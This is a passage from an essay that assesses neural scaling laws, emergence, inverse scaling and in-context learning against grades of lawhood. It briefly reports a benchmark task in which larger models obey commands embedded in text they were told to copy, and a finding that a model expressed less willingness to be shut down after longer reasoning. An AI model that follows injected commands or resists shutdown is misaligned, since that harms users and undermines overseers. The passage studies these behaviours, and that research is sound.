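| None | about 0.88 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.70 |
| Correct the warmup, in which the steps gradually get larger | 0.60 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.52 |

The last of these results came from runs with a constant learning rate, so a mismatched learning-rate schedule cannot be the main reason for the disagreement. Barkeshli and colleagues later reproduced most of the disagreement in networks with only two layers, just by changing whether the parameter count included the embedding table.

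The episode resembles the early history of thermometers. Both teams had measured carefully and found smooth curves, but they meant different things by "size". It took about four years to establish this. In the meantime, according to Hoffmann and colleagues, developers followed Kaplan's result and built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

### How far the laws hold

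The scaling laws clearly do more than summarize past cases. Hoffmann's team predicted that Chinchilla would beat Gopher, and it did, using about 190 times as much compute as the largest of the nine budgets they had compared. That makes their law a predictive regularity, the second of the four grades. But the test was fairly coarse, because one of their three methods had put the best size at 40 billion parameters rather than Chinchilla's 70 billion, and they trained no 40-billion-parameter model for comparison.

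Good evidence also supports the third grade, an invariant generalization. Researchers set the model size and the amount of data themselves, and the loss changes as the curve predicts. The curve keeps its form when they change the network's design, its shape or the optimizer. Hoffmann's team repeated part of their study on another collection of web text and on computer code, and again found that model size and data should grow about equally. Kaplan's models also improved on books and Wikipedia, which they had not trained on, at about the same rate as on text like their training data. Their loss on books and Wikipedia was higher by a roughly constant amount.

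Other changes do break the pattern. The formula assumes that every token is new. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) surveyed more than 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and report that repeating the same text up to about four times works well, but the benefit falls to nothing after about sixteen. They add that some designs deviate from the usual curves, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

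The choice of data can also make the curve steeper. Hestness and colleagues had suspected that beating the power law would require changing the data set, because each new example would have to give the model more information than the last. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues beat it in theory and in experiments by selecting training examples instead of adding them at random.

Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent, but it now seems that even changes to the network can. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models with a different rule for adjusting the starting weights and step sizes to the width of the network, the exponent for model size rose from about 0.35 to 0.5. They call this result preliminary, and the runs also differed in some other settings.

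The vague form of the law, that loss falls toward a floor as a power of model size and of the amount of data, therefore reaches the third grade for ordinary language models that read each text once. The exact constants do not, because they need refitting in each new setting, like those of the species-area law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as "a local empirical model" and not a universal theorem. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) limits clear scaling laws to the relation between the number of parameters, the amount of text from one fixed source, and the loss on more text from that source. It criticizes using the term for anything that improves with more compute. I think this narrower use is right, and it matters for safety because a developer who changes the training data has left the conditions in which the law was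 tested.

### Rival explanations

Researchers have proposed several competing derivations that could lift the laws to the fourth grade.

One explanation starts from the dimension of the data. An image contains millions of numbers, but realistic images vary in far fewer ways, so they lie on something like a curved surface (a manifold) in the space of possible images. A network with more parameters can divide this surface into smaller pieces and approximate each one. Dividing a line into ten times as many pieces makes each piece ten times shorter, but dividing a plane into ten times as many squares makes each square only about three times narrower. With *N* parameters and *d* dimensions, the width of a piece shrinks as 1/*N*^(1/*d*), so the error falls with an exponent of *c*/*d*, where *c* depends on how well the network fits each piece. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the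 Data Distribution*, puts *c* at 4 or more for a common type of network. An exponent of 0.35 would then mean that the data have at least 11 dimensions. The idea suits images better than language. Barkeshli and colleagues object that text is a sequence of separate tokens, with no obvious surface to divide up.

Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested that a model instead learns many separate skills, the most frequently useful first. Suppose that learning the *k*th skill lowers the loss in proportion to 1/*k*^(*s*+1). A model with room for *n* skills still lacks all the later ones, and the loss from these adds up to

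Σₖ₍ₖ>ₙ₎ 1/*k*^(*s*+1) ≈ 1/(*s* *n*ˢ)

This is a power law in *n*, and also in model size if the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The derivation works, but it assumes that the usefulness of skills follows a power law, and that assumption is nearly as hard to explain as the scaling law itself.

Brill tries to remove this assumption with percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly connected points form clusters. In his model, a cluster is a set of situations that call for the same behavior. Near a critical density of connections, clusters of all sizes appear, and their sizes follow a power law, as Michaud's explanation requires for skills. Above that density, one giant cluster dominates, and the problem becomes approximating a single surface. Both earlier explanations are therefore special cases of Brill's theory. But Brill tested the theory only on artificial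 data generated from it, and he leaves open how to convert his measure of model size into parameters.

Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* explains the scaling of loss by the network's width and depth. A model has to represent many more features than its layers have units, so the features overlap (superposition) and interfere with one another. Liu finds that this interference adds a loss proportional to 1/width, and that layers mostly average out one another's errors, which leaves a loss proportional to 1/depth. A Transformer's parameter count *N*, excluding the embedding table, is proportional to depth × width². If depth and width grow in proportion, *N* grows as the cube of either, so both losses fall as 1/*N*^(1/3). That exponent is very close to the fitted values of 0.34 and 0.35, which is impressive for such a simple argument, but several theories can produce an exponent near a third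 with a suitable choice of dimension or skills.

Simon and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that no framework could yet robustly predict scaling-law exponents across realistic settings, though they named one recent exception that was still in progress.

### Predicting an exponent from the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two properties of the text to predict how fast the loss falls with more data, without fitting any parameters to the observed losses.

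One property is how quickly the connection between tokens weakens with distance. The word "doctor" makes "patient" more likely a few words later, but hardly affects a word three pages later. For each distance *n*, Cagnetta and colleagues measured how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs *n* places apart than it would by chance. The strongest pattern in these differences shrinks roughly as 1/*n*ᵝ.

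The other property is how much a longer context helps. A reader who has seen the previous twenty words can guess the next one much better than a reader who has seen only the last word. The remaining uncertainty about the next token falls toward its limit roughly as 1/*n*ᵞ, where *n* is now the number of previous tokens.

The derivation takes three steps:

1. In a sample of *D* tokens, chance alone produces apparent connections of a size around 1/√*D*. A model can detect a real connection at distance *n* only if 1/*n*ᵝ is larger than this.
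2. The greatest distance at which the model can use the context therefore grows as *D* raised to the power 1/(2β).
3. At that distance, the avoidable uncertainty is 1/*n*ᵞ. Substituting the distance from step 2 gives a loss that falls as a power of *D* with exponent γ/(2β).

More data thus helps mainly by letting the model use words from further back. With β = 0.88, ten times as much text makes the useful context about 3.7 times as long.

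Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from longer context, γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Fading of connections, β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

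The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their margins of error over most of the range. The theory also passed a more detailed test. The loss follows a different curve after 5 tokens of context than after 50, but when Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the curves by the amounts that β and γ require, nearly all of them fell on top of one another. A wrong theory would be much less likely to line up a whole family of curves by luck than to match two exponents.

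Only part of the prediction comes from the text. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because almost every sequence of twenty words occurs only once and so nobody can measure γ by counting. This would be circular if γ depended on the model, but several kinds of network, including some that are not Transformers, gave about the same value. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context within its reach. They checked this assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and expect it to fail for shallow networks.

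In these experiments the useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. The theory also covers only the data exponent, not the one for model size. Within those limits, the theory is the closest that scaling laws have come to the fourth grade. It also implies that the law should stop holding when the useful context becomes as long as the longest context the model can read.

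### Power laws without language

Barkeshli and colleagues replaced language with random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 lines. Each step of a walk followed a randomly chosen line to the next point. They trained two-layer Transformers to predict that next point. The loss fell as a power law in both model size and amount of data, even though neither the network nor the walks contain a power law and correlations between steps fade exponentially.

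They then returned in stages to data that was more like language. One data set reproduced only the frequencies of pairs of neighboring tokens in English. Others consisted of text generated by very small Transformers.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| English word-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer Transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
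| Text from a two-layer Transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| English web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The loss fell more slowly with model size as the data became more like real language, while the data exponent changed little after the random walk.

In a random walk, only the current point helps predict the next one. More data therefore can't help by extending the useful context, which rules out the mechanism that Cagnetta and colleagues describe. The data also contain no skills whose usefulness follows a power law. Either explanation could still hold for language, since the same pattern can have different causes in different settings. But these results show that a power law in the loss is weak evidence for any explanation of it. Predicting the exponent from independent measurements provides better evidence.

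Barkeshli and colleagues compared their power laws only with exponential curves, which usually fitted at least five times worse. A curve closer in shape to a power law might have fitted about as well, as with the sizes of cities and wildfires. Their data exponents are also hard to compare with the much smaller ones of Cagnetta and colleagues, who did not subtract a floor from the loss when they lined up their curves. Subtracting a floor can change an exponent by a factor of two, so some of the difference may come from the fitting method.

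### Laws about networks or about data?

*The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) argues that scaling laws mainly describe data. On this view, natural data have a few large patterns and ever more small ones, and any sufficiently flexible network learns the large ones first. Larger networks and longer training pick up smaller patterns, as a larger telescope or a longer exposure reveals more detail, so the loss curve reflects how much detail is left to find. The essay calls the view "pretty uncertain", and a follow-up, *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), maintains it.

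The shared exponents that Hestness and colleagues found across designs support this view, as do the differences between TinyStories and WikiText. But the random walk produced a power law even though it has no ever-finer detail of this kind. The exponent for model size also seems to depend on how developers set up the network, and Liu derives it from width and depth alone. Even Cagnetta and colleagues have to assume that the network is not slow to use the context within its reach, because a slow one would have a different exponent.

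So the laws seem to describe how a class of networks learns from a kind of data. Cagnetta and colleagues compare this to physics, where very different materials can behave identically near a phase transition, such as when a magnet loses its magnetism. Physicists group such materials into universality classes. If Transformers and other deep networks belong to the same class, they should all have the same data exponent on any given text, even though some will have a lower loss. Researchers could test this by training several kinds of network on several texts that differ in β and γ. Convolutional networks, an older design, have already learned faster from data than Transformers on artificial languages with a simple hierarchical structure. If that also happened with real text, the exponent would depend on the network as well as the language.

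## Abilities, emergence and inverse scaling

People who use a language model mostly want to know whether the next one will add correctly, write working code or obey a command that someone has hidden in an email. They can't learn this from a law for the loss, partly because the loss is an average. Suppose that predicting one token in ten thousand takes arithmetic, and that a model learns to add, so that its probability for those tokens rises from 1 percent to 60 percent. Its loss on them drops from 4.6 to 0.5, but its average loss drops by only 0.0004. The two fits of the Chinchilla formula differed by about 0.03, so a change this small would be undetectable. Biderman and colleagues cite an experiment in which the loss curve was smooth, and sudden breakthroughs in particular skills became visible only when the researchers split the loss by type of example.

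Lower loss can also make behavior worse. A model that gets better at predicting web text also gets better at predicting the mistakes and falsehoods in it. Predicting a model's behavior from its loss therefore requires further regularities, which researchers have to find and test separately.

### The weak and the strong scaling hypothesis

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses that people often conflate when they claim that scale brings intelligence. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's loss on unseen text falls as a power of its training compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the loss falls.

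The weak hypothesis is easy to falsify, since it would fail if the loss stopped falling while compute kept growing. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find it uninteresting by itself, because the loss matters only for its supposed connection with ability. That connection rests on what they call the compression hypothesis. A model cannot memorize all text, so to predict well it has to find compact summaries of the regularities behind the text. Some researchers believe these summaries amount to simulations of the world. There is a little evidence for this. For example, a model trained on the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board that influenced its moves.

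Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can falsify the strong hypothesis, because it does not specify which abilities will emerge or when. If a larger model can suddenly do something new, the hypothesis's supporters count that as a success. If it can't, they can expect the ability in the next larger one. Cognitive scientists also call some human abilities emergent, but they start from abilities that people are known to have and try to explain them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want AI researchers to name the abilities in advance and to preregister their predictions by publishing them before running the experiment.

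This criticism is right about the hypothesis as worded, but the wording is easy to fix. For example, a test could show that the prediction "A model trained with ten times the compute will solve 60 percent of these problems" is false. Whether anyone can make such predictions accurately is a harder question, and the answer depends on whether abilities really appear without warning.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

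In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. They collected dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved sharply. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

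Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed when scaled to 540 billion parameters, with no major change to either.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced most of these jumps to the scoring. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is exactly right. Suppose that an answer has *L* tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

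exact-match accuracy = *p*ᴸ

expected number of wrong tokens = *L*(1 − *p*)

For an answer of ten tokens, these give very different pictures of the same improvement.

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Exact match barely rises as accuracy per token goes from 0.5 to 0.7, but it gains 25 points as accuracy goes from 0.9 to 0.95. On a chart of exact match against model size, steady improvement would therefore look like a long run of near-zero scores followed by a sudden jump. A test with few questions exaggerates this. A model with a true exact-match accuracy of 0.1 percent has about a 90 percent chance of getting none of 100 questions right, so it would seem to lack the ability.

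Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect. On a question with two options, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.49 gets no credit, and one that gives it 0.51 gets full credit.

Schaeffer's team tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smaller models beat chance. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a harsh enough metric.

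As they acknowledge, the independence assumption is false, because one wrong digit often leads to another. This weakens the argument only slightly, since the jumps shrank in real data too. But the argument leaves several things unexplained.

The argument derives one curve from another, the curve for accuracy per token, but does not explain why that accuracy passes 0.9 at one model size and not at a size ten times larger. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-bench tasks the loss on correct answers improved while the scores were still flat. They pointed out that this does not let anyone predict where the scores will start to rise. It also does not explain why the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning suddenly improve.

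Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, review evidence that training runs that differ only in random seed can split into two groups, one with an ability and one without it. If every run improved smoothly, runs of the same size should form a single group, unless the metric has a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes at the same moment in several continuous measures, including the length of the words the models produced.

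The harsh metric is the right one for many purposes. If only nine of the ten digits in an account number are correct, a bank transfer goes to the wrong account. The metric argument shows that many jumps were less mysterious than they looked, but a user who needs exact answers will still see a jump from a useless model to a useful one.

Berti and colleagues would decide whether an ability is emergent by looking inside the model for a compact mechanism that produces it. Researchers have not yet applied this test to most of the 137 abilities that Wei's team listed.

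### Predicting scores in advance

If the metric effect fully explained the jumps, researchers could predict the smooth curve and then calculate the jumps from it. OpenAI did something like this in 2023, a year before Rushing and Gomez-Lavin asked for such predictions. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. Average performance followed the curve, although performance on some problems got worse with scale.

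Success on one benchmark does not show how often such forecasts work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether performance on each rose along a smooth, simple curve as the loss fell. It did for 18 tasks (39 percent). On the others, performance declined, both rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to judge. Yet the average error over many tasks had been predictable in the earlier study, much as the loss is predictable when individual skills are not.

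The curves also depended on details that seem unimportant. One way to compare two training sets is to plot task performance against each model's loss on some third text. On a question-answering task, the training set that looked better when the third text was web pages looked worse when the third text was computer code. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one laboratory's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, which offered a different number of answer choices. The 39 percent figure therefore describes one set of experiments and may not apply to others.

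A group at Apple had more success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted their accuracy *Q* directly from the training compute *C*:

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵃ

*A* and *a* are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

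The formula produces an S-shaped curve. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −log *Q*, a model that starts at 1 percent accuracy reaches 10, 32, 56, 75 and 87 percent over five such increases. Schaeffer's argument, though intended to cast doubt on emergence, gives a reason to expect the same formula, at least on tests with exact answers. If −log *p* for each token falls as a power of compute, then −log *p*ᴸ falls with the same exponent, because it is *L* times as large.

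Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants to their smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2 percentage points across 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula had an average error of 2.5 points, although each formula was more accurate on six of the benchmarks.

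These are real predictions, but they don't cover what the strong scaling hypothesis is about. The fit excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because the small scores were too noisy. It can therefore forecast how fast an ability will grow once it has begun to appear, but not when a missing ability will appear. The predictions also extrapolate by a factor of only 6.7, compared with about 190 in the test of Chinchilla.

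Other researchers have given up on simple formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curves, and it worked on families of models it had not been trained on. This may be the best tool for a developer who only wants a forecast, but it adds a second network that nobody understands.

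Part of the irregularity may come from careless training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied training settings such as the step size. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not find even the scaling law for the loss. It became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models were far more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a study that tunes all its models lightly will make the small ones look worse than they are. This noise also affects scores on tasks, which have other sources of noise as well.

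Lourie and colleagues also build on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they divide text into tokens. Loss would therefore be a good summary of a model, but only for a given body of training text, and researchers would still have to measure how each ability depends on it. Post-training then changes the abilities again. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore examines what score developers could attain after post-training with a given pretraining budget, instead of what score a particular recipe will give.

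Predictions of accuracy on established benchmarks reach the second of the four grades, a predictive regularity, when the training recipe is fixed and the increase in compute is modest. They do not reach the third. Researchers set the compute themselves, so the experiments are proper interventions, but changing the number of answer choices can change the shape of the curve. Parts of the strong hypothesis that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin discuss now have falsifiable versions that have passed tests, but the part about wholly new abilities still has none.

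### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The most direct challenge to the idea that lower loss means better behavior is inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models grow. Ian McKenzie and others ran a public contest to find cases, the Inverse Scaling Prize, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions each, with results for GPT-3 models of several sizes. The organizers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which kept entrants from tailoring their questions to the quirks of one model family. Because marking wrong answers as right can also produce inverse scaling, the organizers paid people to answer a sample of the questions, and their answers matched the official ones at least 98 percent of the time.

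Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize of $5,000. Nobody won the second prizes or the grand prize of $100,000, mainly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure it identified would matter in the real world.

Soon afterwards, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on all eleven tasks. The largest version of PaLM used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. The table lists each task, the cause the organizers proposed for it, and the trend across PaLM models.

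| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause | Trend in PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its typing error | Strong prior | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | Strong prior | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Give the first digit of π after the prompt redefines π as 462 | Strong prior | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalize a sentence that contains a command, without obeying it | Strong prior | Inverse |
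| Modus Tollens | Judge this inference: if John has a pet he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet | Unwanted imitation | U-shaped |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern such as A, B, A, B, A | Distractor task | Inverse |
| NeQA | Choose what a beagle is *not*: a dog or a pigeon | Distractor task | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to two significant figures, not two decimal places | Distractor task | U-shaped |
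| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that would help answer a question, not the one already given | Distractor task | Inverse |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet also won | Misleading examples | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after many examples with one answer and a last one with another | Misleading examples | Positive |

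A strong prior is a tendency from pretraining that outweighs the prompt. A larger model has memorized more sayings, so it more often fails to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" when instructed to. Unwanted imitation means copying human errors, such as the mistakes people often make with modus tollens. A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering the beagle question without the "not". Misleading examples are correct but share an accidental feature that a capable model can learn.

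The contest also showed that models post-trained to follow instructions had stronger inverse scaling on Resisting Correction, even though the task consists of following an instruction.

On six tasks, PaLM's performance fell with size and then rose again, which Wei and colleagues call U-shaped scaling. They suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor task, so they guess; medium models do the distractor task and fall below chance; and large models do the real task. This explanation fits the curves, but they call it speculative and did not test it. It also doesn't predict how large a model has to be before its performance recovers. To predict that, researchers would need to measure ability on the two tasks separately, which is difficult because the tasks can help as well as hinder each other.

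Recovery was often incomplete. On several tasks the largest PaLM was still no better than the smallest. GPT-4 did very well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, but on Memo Trap it scored below every GPT-3 model. Trends can also reverse for the worse, as on Prompt Injection, where models improved until about 10²¹ operations as they learned to copy the sentence, then got worse as they learned to follow the command inside it.

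The prompt mattered as much as model size. Adding one solved example to the prompt turned all four of PaLM's remaining inverse scaling trends flat or U-shaped. When the example also showed the reasoning, PaLM models of every size scored close to 100 percent on the Modus Tollens task.

Scoring also contributed. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "yes", so a model that leans slightly toward "no" can drop from 100 percent to near zero. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, appears in both literatures. McKenzie and colleagues list it as inverse scaling because larger models repeated more of the misconceptions, while Wei, Tay and colleagues list it as an emergent ability because the largest Gopher model suddenly did well. Both descriptions are accurate for the models each team considered.

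Most of the prize trends held for the private models, so for a time they were predictive regularities. Seven of the eleven did not continue in PaLM. Those seven returned to the first grade and now only summarize a range of past models, as the Titius-Bode rule did for planets after Neptune was discovered. The proposed causes have lasted better than the trends. A developer who knows that familiar text can lead a model to ignore an instruction knows what kind of question to test, even without knowing which models will fail it.

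Inverse scaling also still appears in ordinary tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined individual questions in standard benchmarks, using open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9 to 11.3 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The effect on those questions was very large, but that is weak evidence, because any search for questions that large models do badly on will also pick up some they missed by chance. The agreement among four model families is more persuasive.

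### When longer reasoning hurts

Developers can also scale the compute a model uses while answering by letting it reason for longer, which usually improves performance. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes performance worse, using nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese developers.

One task begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", continues with irrelevant mathematics, and ends with the question of how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with long reasoning. OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the irrelevant material, but when a trivial question looked like a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox, it tried to solve the puzzle. Adding more irrelevant sentences improved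 o3's score, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognize.

In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model a few solved examples largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues compared short and long reasoning in two ways. In the first set-up, they told the models how much to reason. In the second, they had each model answer the same question five times and sorted the answers by length. Only the first is an intervention in Woodward's sense. A model that gets confused while answering will write more and is also more likely to be wrong, so in the second set-up length may be only a symptom of the confusion. The most dramatic result, a fall in DeepSeek R1's accuracy from 70 to 30 percent, appeared only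 when they sorted answers by length. The result for Claude Opus 4 appeared in both set-ups, so it is much better evidence that long reasoning itself lowered accuracy.

They also asked questions about safety. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed willingness to be switched off in 60 percent of its answers with short reasoning and 47 percent with long reasoning, while o3's rate rose slightly with longer reasoning. Most other safety questions showed no clear trend. Performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks hardly declined with longer reasoning, so making a model larger and letting it reason for longer seem to cause different failures.

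Research in 2026 has narrowed the conditions under which longer reasoning makes answers worse. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted answers by length on several benchmarks. With distracting material present, longer answers were worse for every model and benchmark tested, whereas without it they were worse on some benchmarks and better on others. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds that accuracy typically rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), longer reasoning began to hurt at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and about 8,000 for hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that only wastes tokens after the model has found the answer from reasoning that makes the model abandon a correct answer. It finds both in the leading reasoning models it tested.

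Longer answers are associated with more errors when the prompt contains distracting material. This is therefore a predictive regularity, since it held for new models and new benchmarks. Interventions also provide evidence for a few models, such as Claude Opus 4, but o3 improved on one of the same tasks when it reasoned for longer, so the third grade would be too generous for reasoning models in general. All of these studies came out before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the leading models of November 2026. The history of U-shaped scaling is a good reason not to assume that the newer models share the weakness or that they have lost it.

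### Trends over calendar time

Much public discussion of AI progress relies on charts that track it over time. The research organization Epoch AI, for example, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Combining benchmarks solves a problem with single tests, which eventually become too easy to tell the best models apart. But as in Moore's law, the date is a proxy for everything that developers change from year to year, including compute, algorithms, data and post-training. If the curve bends upward, the chart doesn't show which of these is responsible. Krajewski's formula is narrow, but it does predict the effect of a given change in compute.

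People also use judgment to forecast AI progress by a given date, and it is hard to learn from their mistakes. This would be true, for example, if a hundred people predicted progress over the same 18 months and nearly all of them underestimated it.

These misses are weak grounds for moving every later forecast upward, because whatever sped up progress in those months would have made nearly all of the forecasts too low together. They are closer to one surprise than to many, and one surprise is little evidence of the direction of the next. The size of a miss can also mislead, because on an S-shaped curve a score moves fastest in the middle of its range. In the worked example for Krajewski's formula, a forecaster who expected a tenth of the actual compute would be wrong by 24 points if the model scored 56 percent, but by only 12 points if it scored 87 percent.

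## In-context learning and explanation by mechanism

A fitted curve can show how performance changes without showing how a model does the task. In some sciences, researchers explain things mainly by finding mechanisms, and they state few laws. If the study of model behavior is like this, it could mature without finding many laws. In-context learning is a model's improvement at a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. It is a good test case because researchers have proposed both mechanisms and curves for it.

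### Laws as things to explain

People who watch a mouth form one consonant while hearing another often hear the one the mouth appears to make, which psychologists call the McGurk effect. The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), points out that nobody explains why a person misheard by citing the McGurk effect, because that only restates what happened. He argues that the laws of psychology are also effects that a theory has to explain, and that they hold because of how a particular kind of system is built, like the regularities of a liver or an engine. On this view, the reversal curse would be an effect too.

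Cummins also separates explanation from prediction. Nobody can predict the path of a falling leaf, although physicists understand falling leaves well. People predicted tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them. Cummins overstates the point when he adds that the explanation did not improve the predictions at all. Since the nineteenth century, makers of tide tables have added together cycles whose periods follow from the motions of the moon and sun, though they still have to measure each cycle's size at each port.

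In his view, psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language. Effects help them choose between explanations. Suppose one machine multiplies by the method taught in school and another by repeated addition. Both give the right answers, but the second takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. This timing effect is interesting mainly because it reveals which method the machine uses.

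According to *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), a mechanistic explanation describes entities and activities organized so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end result. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that cross a gap, bind to receptors and change the voltage of the second cell. The explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what activity leads from one step to the next. Machamer and colleagues find few uses for universal laws in neurobiology and molecular biology. Ohm's law describes part of how nerve cells signal, but no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA.

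This strengthens the reply that a science with few laws can still be mature, since neurobiology has shared explanations without laws. But a mechanism is a shared explanation only if it holds for many systems. According to Biderman and colleagues, most studies of circuits (groups of components that carry out a task) examine one model, often at a single point in its training. A researcher who finds a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 usually doesn't know whether the next larger GPT-2 has it too.

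### What models do with examples

If a model given the prompt "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, apple:" continues with "pomme", it has picked up the task from two examples. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it reported that the largest version answered 64.3 percent of a set of trivia questions correctly with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with several. Larger models generally gained more from examples.

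The order of the examples can matter as much as their number. In 2021 Tony Zhao and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 the same four examples of film reviews in different orders. Its accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones ranged from 54 percent, close to guessing, to 93 percent. Yao Lu and colleagues found similar variation in models of several sizes, and an order that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

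Researchers have disagreed about whether the answers in a prompt's examples need to be right. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the answers with random ones, and the accuracy of 12 models usually fell by less than 5 points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the format, the kind of text and the possible answers. Other researchers objected that the drop was much larger on some tasks.

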